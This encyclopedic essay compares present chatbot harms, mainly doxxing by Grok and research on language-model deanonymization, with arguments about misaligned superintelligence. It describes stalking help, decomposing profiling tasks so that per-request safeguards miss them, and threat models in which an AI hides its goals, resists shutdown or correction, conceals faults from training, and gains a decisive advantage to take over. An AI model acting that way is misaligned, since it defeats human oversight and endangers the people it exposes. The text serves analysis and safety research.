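# Misaligned superintelligence and present-day language model harms: whether they differ in kind and how they interact

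## The two sets of problems and what is in dispute

Language models are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and many can also search the web, write code and operate other software. They already harm people, for example by exposing private information. Some researchers also fear that a future AI system far more capable than any person could pursue goals nobody intended, and that nobody could stop it. AI researchers have argued for years about whether these problems differ in kind or only in scale, and how they relate.

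One present-day harm is doxxing, which means revealing or compiling someone's identifying details without their consent. In the late 2025 article *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, Harrison Dupré describes typing a private person's name and the word "address" into Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, and often getting back a current home address.

The standard example of the other worry is a thought experiment in which someone builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI system much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and it ends up with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) explains that great intelligence does not by itself bring humane goals, so the system could be brilliant and pursue nothing except paperclips. It would have reason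 to resist being switched off, because it could not make paperclips while off. It would also have reason to stop people from editing its goal, and to hide that goal until it was strong enough to win a fight over it. Almost any other goal would give it the same reasons.

If such a system prevailed, the result would be an existential catastrophe. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) uses "existential risk" to mean the risk of an outcome that permanently destroys humanity's potential, and considers two such outcomes, one in which everyone dies and one in which people survive but permanently lose control of the world.

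### What misalignment means

Dung calls an AI system aligned if it tries to do what its designers want it to do, and misaligned if it tries to do something else. Trying here means having a goal, which need not imply having a mind. A system has a goal if ascribing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. In this sense, an ordinary chess program can have the goal of capturing the queen.

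A system can fail through lack of skill without being misaligned. Dung imagines a crude chess program that loses even to mediocre opponents. Its designer is disappointed, but the program is incapable rather than misaligned, because it is trying to win. Nor does good behaviour prove alignment. People sometimes do what others want because they share the goal, and sometimes because someone has leverage over them. An AI system might likewise behave well only because its operators keep it under control.

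Dung also sets aside the question of whose values a system should serve. A system perfectly aligned with malicious designers will do malicious things. The technical problem of getting a system to pursue the goals its designers chose is therefore separate from the ethical problem of which goals they ought to choose. Some critics dislike the word "misalignment". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, think it is a euphemism when applied to a biased automated decision that deprives someone of a job. On Dung's definition, such a decision may not even count as misalignment if the designers were content with how the system made decisions.

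The same goes for Grok. If xAI set no limit on requests for addresses, then Grok is doing what xAI built it to do when it looks up an address and hands it over. It is therefore aligned with xAI, however bad the result for the person who lives there. If xAI trained Grok to refuse and it answered anyway, that could count as misalignment.

It is unclear which of these happened. Harrison Dupré checked Grok's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safeguards. There xAI promises filters against harmful requests but does not list requests for personal information among them. The company's terms of service forbid users to violate anyone's privacy, but this is only weak evidence that xAI wanted Grok to refuse, because the terms bind users and do not change the model. The company did not comment. *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025),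 an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents, counts the leak as harm that had already occurred. One assessment in the entry calls it a "misuse or malfunction", which leaves the cause open.

### Two scales: cause and size

The leaked address and the paperclip machine differ in both severity and cause. The leak harms one household and results from a careless developer or a malicious user, while the paperclip machine harms the whole species by pursuing a goal of its own. Either factor could account for any other difference between the two cases, so it helps to consider them separately. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) does this by sorting risks once by cause and once by severity.

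Four labels for the causes of harm are in common use. Misuse is harm that a person directs an AI system to cause or assist in. An accident is harm that neither the user nor the system intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls accidents "mistakes". Its example is an agent (a language model or similar system set up to take a series of actions by itself) that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. The paper uses "knowingly" so broadly that it covers even a bias that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

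Structural harm comes from how people and companies build, sell and use AI across a society, and nobody can trace it to one faulty output. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue for adding this category and suggest identifying it by asking whether the danger would have stayed about the same if any one person had behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

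Grey and Segerie classify harms by size. Individual and local harms include a privacy leak or a regional power cut. Catastrophic harms affect roughly a tenth of the world's population, but recovery is possible, whereas existential harms are too severe to recover from. The grid below combines the catastrophic and existential levels in one column.

| Cause | Harm to individuals or a community | Harm to much or all of humanity |
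|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A stalker asks a chatbot for a victim's home address and gets it | The people who control an obedient superintelligence use it to rule everyone else |
| Accident | A chatbot confuses two people with similar names and gives out a stranger's address | The same unnoticed fault in many AI agents brings down power grids across continents |
| Misalignment | A chatbot insults a user, although its developer wants it to be polite and it is able to be | A superintelligence takes control from humanity in pursuit of a goal nobody intended |
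| Structure | Data brokers, search tools and chatbots together make private addresses easy to find | AI makes nuclear forces easier to locate, and a frightened government strikes first |

The usual contrast leaves out small-scale misalignment. Dung's examples are language models that make offensive or confidently false statements, and game-playing programs that exploit loopholes in how their designers score them. False statements are hard to classify because of the chess problem. A model that never learned a fact lacks skill, while one that has the right answer and gives another is more plausibly misaligned. Shah and colleagues give an example of the second kind, in which an AI's confident answers pass human checking although the AI knows they are wrong.

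Large-scale misuse is easy to overlook because a superintelligence that obeys its owners sounds like a good outcome. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that it may not be. They write about AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they define as AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than humans, so for present purposes it is the same as superintelligence. Anyone who wants to seize power with such a machine needs it to follow instructions, so alignment removes the danger of the machine taking over but also gives a would-be dictator what they need. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. They do not think the dilemma is unavoidable, and they look to good governance, among other things, to contain that risk.

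The entry for a large accident is the least certain of the eight. Shah and colleagues describe one agent and one power cut, so a fault that spreads across continents is an extrapolation from their case. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, because ordinary testing works well when there is no adversary.

The nuclear example comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe. Deterrence depends on each side being able to retaliate after an attack, and AI might help one side find the other's missiles and submarines. The side that feels exposed would then have a reason to escalate early, and the resulting war need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this is. A smaller structural case is already visible in doxxing by chatbots, which Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, ties to data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal records.

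The rows overlap more than a table suggests. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe an Uber self-driving car that killed a person in 2018. The car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles. What first looked like an accident caused by a failure of machine vision therefore had a structural cause. Shah and colleagues likewise say that their areas overlap and do not cover everything.

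Negligence is the most awkward omission in the case of chatbots and home addresses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* places negligent but unintended events somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replies that "accident" already implies blame when a company has released a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing.

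DeepMind's definition of misuse also has an odd consequence, because it requires that the user act against the developer's intent. If xAI really set no limit, a stalker who asks Grok for an address is not misusing it in this sense, and Grok is not misaligned when it answers. A developer could forbid nothing, and then in effect no harm would count as either misuse or misalignment. Grey and Segerie's definition avoids this problem because it depends only on whether a human meant to do harm, and it seems better for present-day cases.

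### How the quarrel became public

Two research communities study these dangers. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias and the social study of technology, and it focuses on fairness, accountability and present harm to people. AI safety focuses on keeping control of advanced AI, and many of its members want above all to prevent human extinction. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers* (Piper, 2022) described the split for general readers in August 2022 and noted that the two groups often worked on similar problems. In November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had recently taken leave to work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience that the communities "despise each other", a remark Häggström considers exaggerated but not baseless. On 30 November Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, attacked the safety side in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing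 a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022), arguing that effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with many members in AI safety, was feeding a race to build harmful systems.

The dispute reached the wider public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Within days Gebru and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 critique of language models, replied through her institute (DAIR, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that its signatories had ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power already under way. In May more than 100 AI professors signed a short warning about extinction,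 according to *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023). Nature's editors answered in June with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, complaining that doomsday talk helps technology firms and lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Price and Connelly (2023) soon wrote a rebuttal, *Nature and the Machines*.

The hostility was never quite equal on both sides. Häggström, whose work is mostly on the safety side, found that calls for the other camp to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), which used a language model to help classify 3,555 papers from the two fields, offers some support for this. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright. But only 32 papers did so, and 95.4% did not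 engage with the other field in any substantial way.

There are also more than two positions. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023), published in the week of the pause letter, describes several groups and notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Bristow and colleagues think that the deepest disagreement is a factual one about how likely AI is to escape human control, and that the familiar labels obscure this. Using "safety" for only one set of problems suggests that someone the police wrongly target because of a biased algorithm has no safety problem. "Near-term" is wrong for discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" is wrong for loss of control if it could happen within a decade. Häggström wants to drop both time labels for much the same reason.

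### Three questions

The first question is whether misaligned superintelligence differs from present harms in kind or only in size. The fairest comparison is within the misalignment row of the grid, between a chatbot that defies its developer in something small and a superintelligence that defies everyone. Dung argues that present language models are already sometimes misaligned, which suggests that the two differ only in size. But Dung also calls misaligned AGI an unprecedented kind of technological risk, because accidents are usually limited in time and space and misuse needs a human, whereas a misaligned AGI could work against people permanently and by itself.

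A separate question is how the two sets of problems, and the work on them, affect each other. A method that makes a chatbot refuse to help a stalker might also help control a far stronger system, or it might stop working once the system becomes that strong. There is also the distraction hypothesis, the claim that concern about existential risk takes attention away from present harms. These questions are largely empirical, and someone can believe the problems differ in kind and still expect work on one to help with the other.

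The last question is who is accountable for what. DAIR holds that the builders of AI systems are accountable, never the systems themselves. This is fairly simple to apply when a chatbot gives out someone's address, though even then a user, a data broker and a developer may each have contributed. Credit is as hard to assign as blame. A company that trains its chatbot to keep addresses private protects real people, but it may also gain an undeserved reputation for making superintelligence safe. Users who find the same chatbot overcautious may turn against alignment research that had nothing to do with its behavior.

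## Measurements of how language models expose private people

A language model can expose someone in four ways. It can repeat personal details memorised in training, look the person up on the web when a user asks, infer facts such as age or home city from the person's writing, or link an account under an invented name to its owner. Until recently, privacy researchers worried mostly about memorisation. For people who are not famous, the other three now look more dangerous, largely because chatbots can search the web.

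### Repeating memorised details

Some of the web text in a language model's training data contains contact details. Because the model learns to predict what comes next, it may reproduce someone's email address when a user supplies the words that came before the address in that text.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested whether models reproduce personal information from their training data. They used 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify a device's internet connection) from the Pile, a public training dataset. They gave each model up to 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the text preceding each item and counted how often it completed the item exactly. The largest model they tested, Pythia-6.9b, is an open model trained on the Pile. It completed 13.6% of the items overall, with about 20% of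 the email addresses but only 3% to 5% of the phone numbers. The smallest model, about a fortieth of the size, completed 2.7% of the items.

Models may guess some of these details from the prompt. An email address often consists of the owner's name and an employer's domain, both of which may already be in the prompt. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how much of each answer the prompt contained. Roughly, they divided the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the answer by the length of the answer. Across 32 languages, their largest model completed about 1% of email addresses and 0.2% of phone numbers. In the successful cases, the prompt contained on average 90% of the email address or 85% of the phone number. When they counted only prompts that contained less than half of the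 answer, the success rate for email addresses fell almost to zero. Many of the completed phone numbers came from prompts that included a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed in one or two digits.

Subramani and colleagues did not control for such clues, so an unknown share of their 13.6% is probably pattern completion. A correct guess still reveals the address, but it is a minor leak if anyone could make the same guess from a name and a company. Both teams also used fairly small, older models because they needed to know what was in the training data, which most developers no longer publish.

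*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested whether 15 models with up to 70 billion parameters assigned a higher probability to true facts about 200 people than to false alternatives. Memorisation rose with the size of the model and with how much the web contained about the person. This suggests that private people are less exposed, since they usually have little written about them.

### Looking people up

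Some language models can reveal far more about individuals when they have web search. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial models the names and employers of 30 computer science researchers who had agreed to take part. Without web search, four of the five models produced no correct facts, and three of the five refused most requests. With search, none of the models tested refused. GPT-4o got 71% of its facts right and the search service Perplexity 53%, although the other three stayed below 10%. Chen and colleagues chose researchers partly because their public records are unusually detailed, which makes them a worst case.

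In December 2025, the technology site Futurism ran a test of Grok that is closer to an ordinary person's situation. Harrison Dupré reports that Futurism entered the names of 33 non-public people into the free web version. Ten queries immediately returned a correct, current home address, seven returned a former address, and four returned a correct work address. In a dozen cases, Grok gave details of other people, often as a list of people with similar names and their supposed addresses, which could send a stalker to the wrong person's home. It flatly refused once. These counts add up to 34, so at least one query falls into two groups. Only the ten correct, current addresses support a claim that Grok reveals where people live now.

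Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses, although the prompts asked only for an address. The 30% success rate is rough, since Harrison Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the names, and even a random sample of 33 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 47%.

At least some of the addresses came from data brokers. Sherman, writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, notes that Futurism's screenshots show one credited as the source. People-search brokers copy public records, link them to a named person and sell the result online, often for a few dollars or less. A stalker once had to know roughly where the target lived and visit a government office there to get these records, but a broker's customer needs only a name and perhaps an approximate age. In the United States, this trade is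 mostly in a legal grey area.

Grok adds convenience. Broker sites are cluttered and hard to read, and Harrison Dupré found that Grok was good at checking them against social media, workplace websites and school records. Futurism did not measure how much effort this saves, which would have required giving the same names to a person with an ordinary search engine. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison. Human experts found about 15 facts per researcher in 18 minutes, all of them correct. The team's GPT-4o agent found about 70 in five minutes, 92% of them correct, but refused to profile 30% of the targets.

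ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined when Futurism gave them comparable requests for addresses. The same three and Meta AI also refused Sherman, who asked only whether they could provide "someone's home address". Sherman named nobody, so there was no address to give, and these refusals do not confirm Futurism's result. When Sherman asked where else to look, Gemini named particular people-search sites. ChatGPT described the type of site, then listed ten by name after one more question. Sherman concedes that a search engine would have led to the same sites.

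By May 2026 the ranking of the chatbots had nearly reversed, at least in a test on one person. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number*, Novak (2026) asked five chatbots for the author's own phone number. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. Grok also refused, even when Novak said it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave a real but outdated number and an old address, apparently from a public records request that Novak had filed in 2016.

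Novak's test is weak evidence that xAI had fixed Grok. Novak asked for a phone number, not an address, Grok recognised that Novak was the person asking, and Novak mentions no fix by the company. The problem also persisted in February, when Grok reportedly published an adult performer's legal name and birthdate without being asked, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443*. Repeating Futurism's test with the same 33 names would be a much better check of whether Grok has been fixed. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) mentions ongoing research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators into how people can use chatbots to find personal information. That research may eventually replace these one-off trials.

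### Inferring traits from writing

People can reveal personal details online without stating them. Chen and colleagues cite a blog post whose writer complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, mentions the price of "34d" in a shop and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. A language model can infer that the writer is a woman aged 45 to 50 who lives in Melbourne. Hook turns are a peculiarity of Melbourne's roads, 34D is a bra size, and the series first aired in 1990.

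Such inferences are often right. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work in which Staab and colleagues had language models infer location, occupation and income from online text. Du and colleagues then built a system of four cooperating agents that extracted personal attributes with 85% to 92% accuracy.

A few traits, such as city, sex and approximate age, do not identify anyone, since Melbourne has well over a hundred thousand women in their late forties. The danger grows as a system combines clues from several places. Chen and colleagues surveyed 60 people, who rated a profile assembled from many sources as a significantly worse invasion of privacy than a single inference. But they disagreed widely about whether investigating public information invades privacy at all.

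### Linking an account to a name

Lermen and colleagues went further and tried to name the author. Their main test used 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. The owners of the profiles had openly linked them to their forum accounts, so the researchers knew the correct matches. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then tried to match the profiles and accounts again.

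Their system has four stages. A language model extracts revealing details from someone's posts, a search narrows the pool to the most similar candidates, a model compares those candidates and picks one or none, and a final step rates confidence in the match. Because the system can decline to answer, measuring its performance takes two numbers: precision, the share of its answers that are correct, and recall, the share of people with a match in the pool whom it correctly identifies.

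For comparison, the researchers adapted an older method that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, giving extra weight to rare films. In the LinkedIn test, the adapted version compared 332 attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages. For the other two tests in the table, the researchers split each Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts, either by community or by date, and tried to match them.

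| Test | Recall of the older method at 99% precision | Recall of the language model system at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles matched to Hacker News accounts | 0.1% | 45.1% |
| Reddit users split between film communities | 0% | 2.8% |
| Reddit users split by date, with a one-year gap | Near 0% | About a third |

Most of the gain in the LinkedIn test came from having a model compare the candidates, as search alone reached only 4.4%. The film test was hard because half of the users mentioned just one film in both places. Among those who mentioned ten or more, recall rose to 48% at the looser standard of 90% precision.

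The researchers also tested an agent that searched the web. Given anonymised summaries of 338 Hacker News users, it correctly named 226 and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per user. They then tested it on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published in redacted form. Of 33 scientists, the agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though nobody could fully verify the matches. According to Lermen and colleagues, these systems rely on the same clues that a skilled investigator would notice, but they cost less.

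Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for the average user, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page are probably not very careful about anonymity. They argue that precision should be less affected, because a well-calibrated system should not make more wrong guesses about other users.

That argument becomes weaker when most of the people an attacker looks for are not in the pool at all. In the tests above, everyone had a match. For other cases the researchers use the formula

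precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of searches that have a true match, T is recall, M is the share of matchable searches that return the wrong person, and F is the share of unmatchable searches that return anyone. They estimate that a version of their system would still reach 9% recall at 90% precision if only one search in 10,000 had a match.

This estimate is much less secure than the 45% because it depends on there being practically no false alarms. In a million such searches, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. A false alarm in just one of every 5,000 unmatchable searches would add about 200 wrong names. The researchers saw no false alarms, but they tested only 5,000 unmatchable searches, so their result is statistically compatible with a true rate of three in 5,000, which would add about 600 wrong names. A government that used such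 a system to hunt for dissidents could accuse many people who had written nothing.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can block this kind of use, because their system divides the job into summarising, searching and ranking, and each request looks ordinary. A safeguard that judges requests one at a time is unlikely to flag them.

The refusal rates in Chen and colleagues' study partly support this. Gemini 2.5 Pro's research mode refused every request to profile someone, but the model refused only 3% of requests inside the team's agent, which broke the job into steps. GPT-4o refused no direct requests but 30% of those made inside the agent, so splitting up a task does not always get it past a model's safeguards. Websites may have better options here than AI companies. Lermen and colleagues suggest that websites limit bulk access to users' posts and detect automated copying.

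### From exposure to injury

None of these experiments can show how often people get hurt. Futurism found that Grok would give out addresses, but did not show that a stalker had used one. Sherman writes that abusers have used data brokers for decades to find, assault and even kill people, so exposed addresses are dangerous. The evidence of such harm from chatbots consists of scattered cases.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* describes a Spanish man who received at least eight misdirected contacts in three months because the two chatbots had listed his personal number as belonging to pharmacies and other businesses. A performer whose legal name Grok revealed reported impersonation accounts and stolen content posted under that name. These cases can't be used to calculate how often chatbots expose people, because victims may never learn how someone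 found them and outsiders do not know how many people ask chatbots for addresses.

### Misuse, developers' choices and misalignment

Using a language model to unmask a pseudonymous critic is misuse, and so is tricking a chatbot into helping with surveillance. *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) reported that chatbots could still be tricked this way in October.

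The developer often shares the blame. In *Elon Musk's Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, a follow-up to the address test, Harrison Dupré reports that Grok gave a detailed plan when asked how a stalker would pursue a former partner. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI declined the same prompts. A real stalker who asked this would be misusing Grok, but the other models' refusals show that xAI could have prevented Grok from answering. xAI could also have prevented Grok from giving out home addresses, so that behavior looks more like a choice or an oversight by xAI than like misalignment.

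Private people can be exposed even when no user means harm. Harrison Dupré reported in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (2026) that in September 2026 a woman shared a video of herself singing with her daughter, and Meta AI began prompting her to look into information about her own family. If the feature worked as designed, Meta chose this, whereas the Spanish engineer's calls were an accident.

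Misalignment is the hardest to establish. The incident database labels the performer's case "unintentional", but software assigned that label, and xAI's intentions are unknown. Nothing suggests that Grok was targeting the performer the way an agent arguably targeted the software maintainer it publicly attacked.

ChatGPT's answer to Novak is a better candidate. ChatGPT had refused requests for home addresses in both December and January, so OpenAI apparently wants it to refuse. But OpenAI may allow details that appear in public documents, or the model may not have recognised that they were private. A researcher could test the second possibility by asking ChatGPT, in a separate conversation, whether it should give out an address found in a public document. If it answers no but gives out such an address anyway, the second possibility becomes less likely.

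## Arguments that a misaligned superintelligence is a different kind of problem

Developers usually fix leaks like these after release. Users or reporters tell them that a chatbot gives out addresses, and they change it and check again. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, credit this cycle with making cars, planes and electricity much safer, and with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

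Two problems differ in kind, in the sense used here, if the method that handles the smaller one stops working on the larger one. A leak that exposes a million people instead of a thousand is more expensive to clean up, but it is the same kind of problem because the developer can still find the fault and fix it. Releasing a system and repairing its faults afterwards might not work for a misaligned superintelligence, for any of four reasons. Its failure might be permanent, it might work against attempts to correct it, it might be able to overpower anyone who tried to stop it, or tests on weaker systems might reveal too little about how it would behave.

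### Failures that nobody can undo

Repeated repairs can limit how many people a harm reaches. Suppose that a chatbot exposes 10,000 people to a harm in its first month, and that a fix at the end of each month halves the number exposed the next month. The monthly totals are 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and so on, and the overall total stays below 20,000 however long this continues.

If developers build ten successive systems, each with an independent 5% chance of an irreversible failure, the chance of at least one such failure is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A fix made after the failure would not help, because the failure would end the series.

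The 40% figure assumes that the ten systems' risks are independent and that the risk never falls. If the systems share a design that is either safe for all of them or unsafe for all of them, the overall chance is only 5%. If developers could halve the risk from each system to the next, the overall chance would stay just under 10% however many systems they built. So learning can limit the total in both examples, but the chatbot's developer learns from the failures themselves, while the developers of the ten systems have to learn from something else, such as tests, near misses and smaller accidents.

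For this argument, a failure counts as irreversible only if it removes humanity's ability to learn from it and recover. Existing technology can also contribute to harm that can't be undone. Abusers have used data brokers to find and kill people, for example, but after such a death other people can still change the product or the law.

An existential catastrophe by definition leaves no chance to learn from the mistake, but this does not show how likely one is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith illustrates the point with a bottle of water. Anyone who takes a sip is betting their life that the water is not poisoned and could not learn from being wrong, yet the sip is sensible because poison is so unlikely. A small experiment near a supervolcano is also sensible if there is good evidence that it could not set off an eruption.

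Not every large AI disaster would be irreversible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that would be: extinction, permanent loss of control, and a collapse in which people survive but permanently lose the ability to sustain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Dung also considers the first two. A financial collapse or a regional war caused by AI would not by itself amount to any of these. People live in many places and circumstances, and some would adapt. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain, with separate evidence for each step, how the harm spreads, why nobody stops it and why the survivors do not recover.

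People could permanently lose control without any dramatic disaster if institutions handed one decision after another to AI systems. Sienicki and Sienicki call for a separate argument for permanence here too, because people who can still replace the systems or change the rules have not lost control for good.

This gap is a serious problem for arguments that go straight from a bad incident to the end of humanity, but less of a problem for the paperclip scenario. People can rebuild after a flood because the flood is over, but a superintelligence that was still running and still had a use for the same land and energy could keep interfering with the recovery.

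### Systems that work against correction

As far as anyone knows, xAI does not have to worry that Grok will try to prevent its own retraining. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied how to control superintelligence for two decades, expects developers to face this problem as AI systems get better at long tasks.

MIRI's *The Problem* uses the example of Stockfish, the leading chess program, which switches plans whenever its opponent blocks one but never stops playing to win. MIRI argues that long, complicated real-world tasks demand the same combination of flexible plans and a fixed goal, because obstacles keep turning up. A system that is good at such tasks will be good at getting round obstacles, including a person who is about to retrain it or switch it off, as in the paperclip scenario. It would have a reason to resist that person even if it had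 no fear of death and no hostility to people.

A system that openly resisted repair would be difficult to fix, but one that hid its faults might be worse. MIRI warns that training a system not to show signs of dangerous reasoning may teach it to hide those signs. Each fix in the chatbot example halves the number of people exposed, whereas each fix to a system that hides its faults might halve only the number of faults the developer sees.

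Much of the argument depends on whether capable systems pursue their goals as steadily as the chess engine Stockfish does. The Hot Mess experiments on model errors were designed to investigate this. The argument also depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek the same few things, such as power, resources and its own survival.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who use this idea run three claims together:

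- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is easy to accept, but the other two claims do not follow from it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people and the law, and so would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it. An AI system could have similar scruples and still be misaligned. Thorstad's example is one that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

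People who expect worse usually point to the ways training can go wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives every living person tumours to speed up its trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old worry that a powerful machine would take its instructions too literally. It is weak evidence about motives because, as MIRI points out, a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. MIRI thinks the more basic difficulty is getting any chosen goal into a system at all.

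Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. Researchers trained one agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to seek the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these cases mostly involve very simple systems, that wider training makes such mistakes rarer, and that none comes close to the ruthlessness that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires.

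Alexander Turner and colleagues tried in 2021 to support instrumental convergence with mathematics. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward in the current state, V* is the total reward that the best possible plan would bring from there, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. E is an average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent can expect to do from a state, if nobody yet knows what it will want.

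Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power. Specifically, suppose one state offers every future that a second state offers, up to a relabeling of states, and more besides. Then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among states give the first state more power than the second as give it less.

For example, an agent that cares about the long run might have to choose between shutting down for good and entering a room with two places where it could stay. If these three final states get rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in a random order, shutdown is the best option a third of the time. If the room has 99 places, and the 100 final states get different rewards in a random order, shutdown is best only 1% of the time.

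Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that we can learn much from it about real agents, because nobody gives an agent its values by shuffling them. Someone who values helping an old woman across the road at 1, and robbing her at −100, could not easily have ended up with those numbers reversed. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime without making this person any more likely to commit a crime.

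Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. Dreamland has so many states that, by Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would go there and never leave, which would give developers an easy way to make agents safe. If that seems absurd because a clever agent would regard all those states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what a clever agent will do.

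Another objection is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of taking over the world. This matters for Thorstad's purposes, but less for whether repair still works, since a system that merely resists shutdown already obstructs repair. The objection about shuffling is more serious because it applies to shutdown too. Developers choose how to train their systems, and may be able to train them to accept correction.

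The remaining part of MIRI's argument is that a system has a reason to resist correction if it pursues a long-term goal that its developers want to change and does not give enough weight to letting them change it. Neither the theorem nor Thorstad's objections can establish how often training will produce such a system.

### Systems strong enough to win

A system that resists correction is only a nuisance as long as people can still switch it off. Carlsmith focuses on when they no longer can, and uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position of an AI that would succeed if it tried to kill or disempower all humans. Once an AI is in that position, people lose one reason they were safe, which is that no AI was able to take over, and they are safe only if it does not choose to.

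Carlsmith interprets the "first critical try", a phrase that often comes up in the debate, as the first time that AI has a decisive strategic advantage. There may be no exact moment when this happens, because the probability that a takeover attempt would succeed could rise gradually from one system to the next. Developers might also not know that AI had gained this advantage.

The advantage could belong to one AI agent or to many together. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as a single agent if they share an origin and work towards the same outcome in the world, so "one agent" could mean a million copies in different data centres.

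| Type of advantage | What would lead to disaster | Carlsmith's view of how to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over without help from the others | Feasible and worth working towards, by keeping the rest of the world strong compared with any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents act together to take over | Harder, because people may need some AI agents to restrain others, though limiting contact between agents could help |
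| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power at around the same time, without any agreement | Harder still, because limiting contact is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without any agreement | Easier than the short-term case, because people have more time to notice and respond |

Coordination is a problem because the obvious defence against a superintelligent hacker is another superintelligence that works on security, and the more people rely on such defenders, the more power the defenders hold collectively. Agents could also act at the same time without any agreement. A war or natural disaster might give many of them an opportunity at once, or one agent's rebellion might encourage others to join in.

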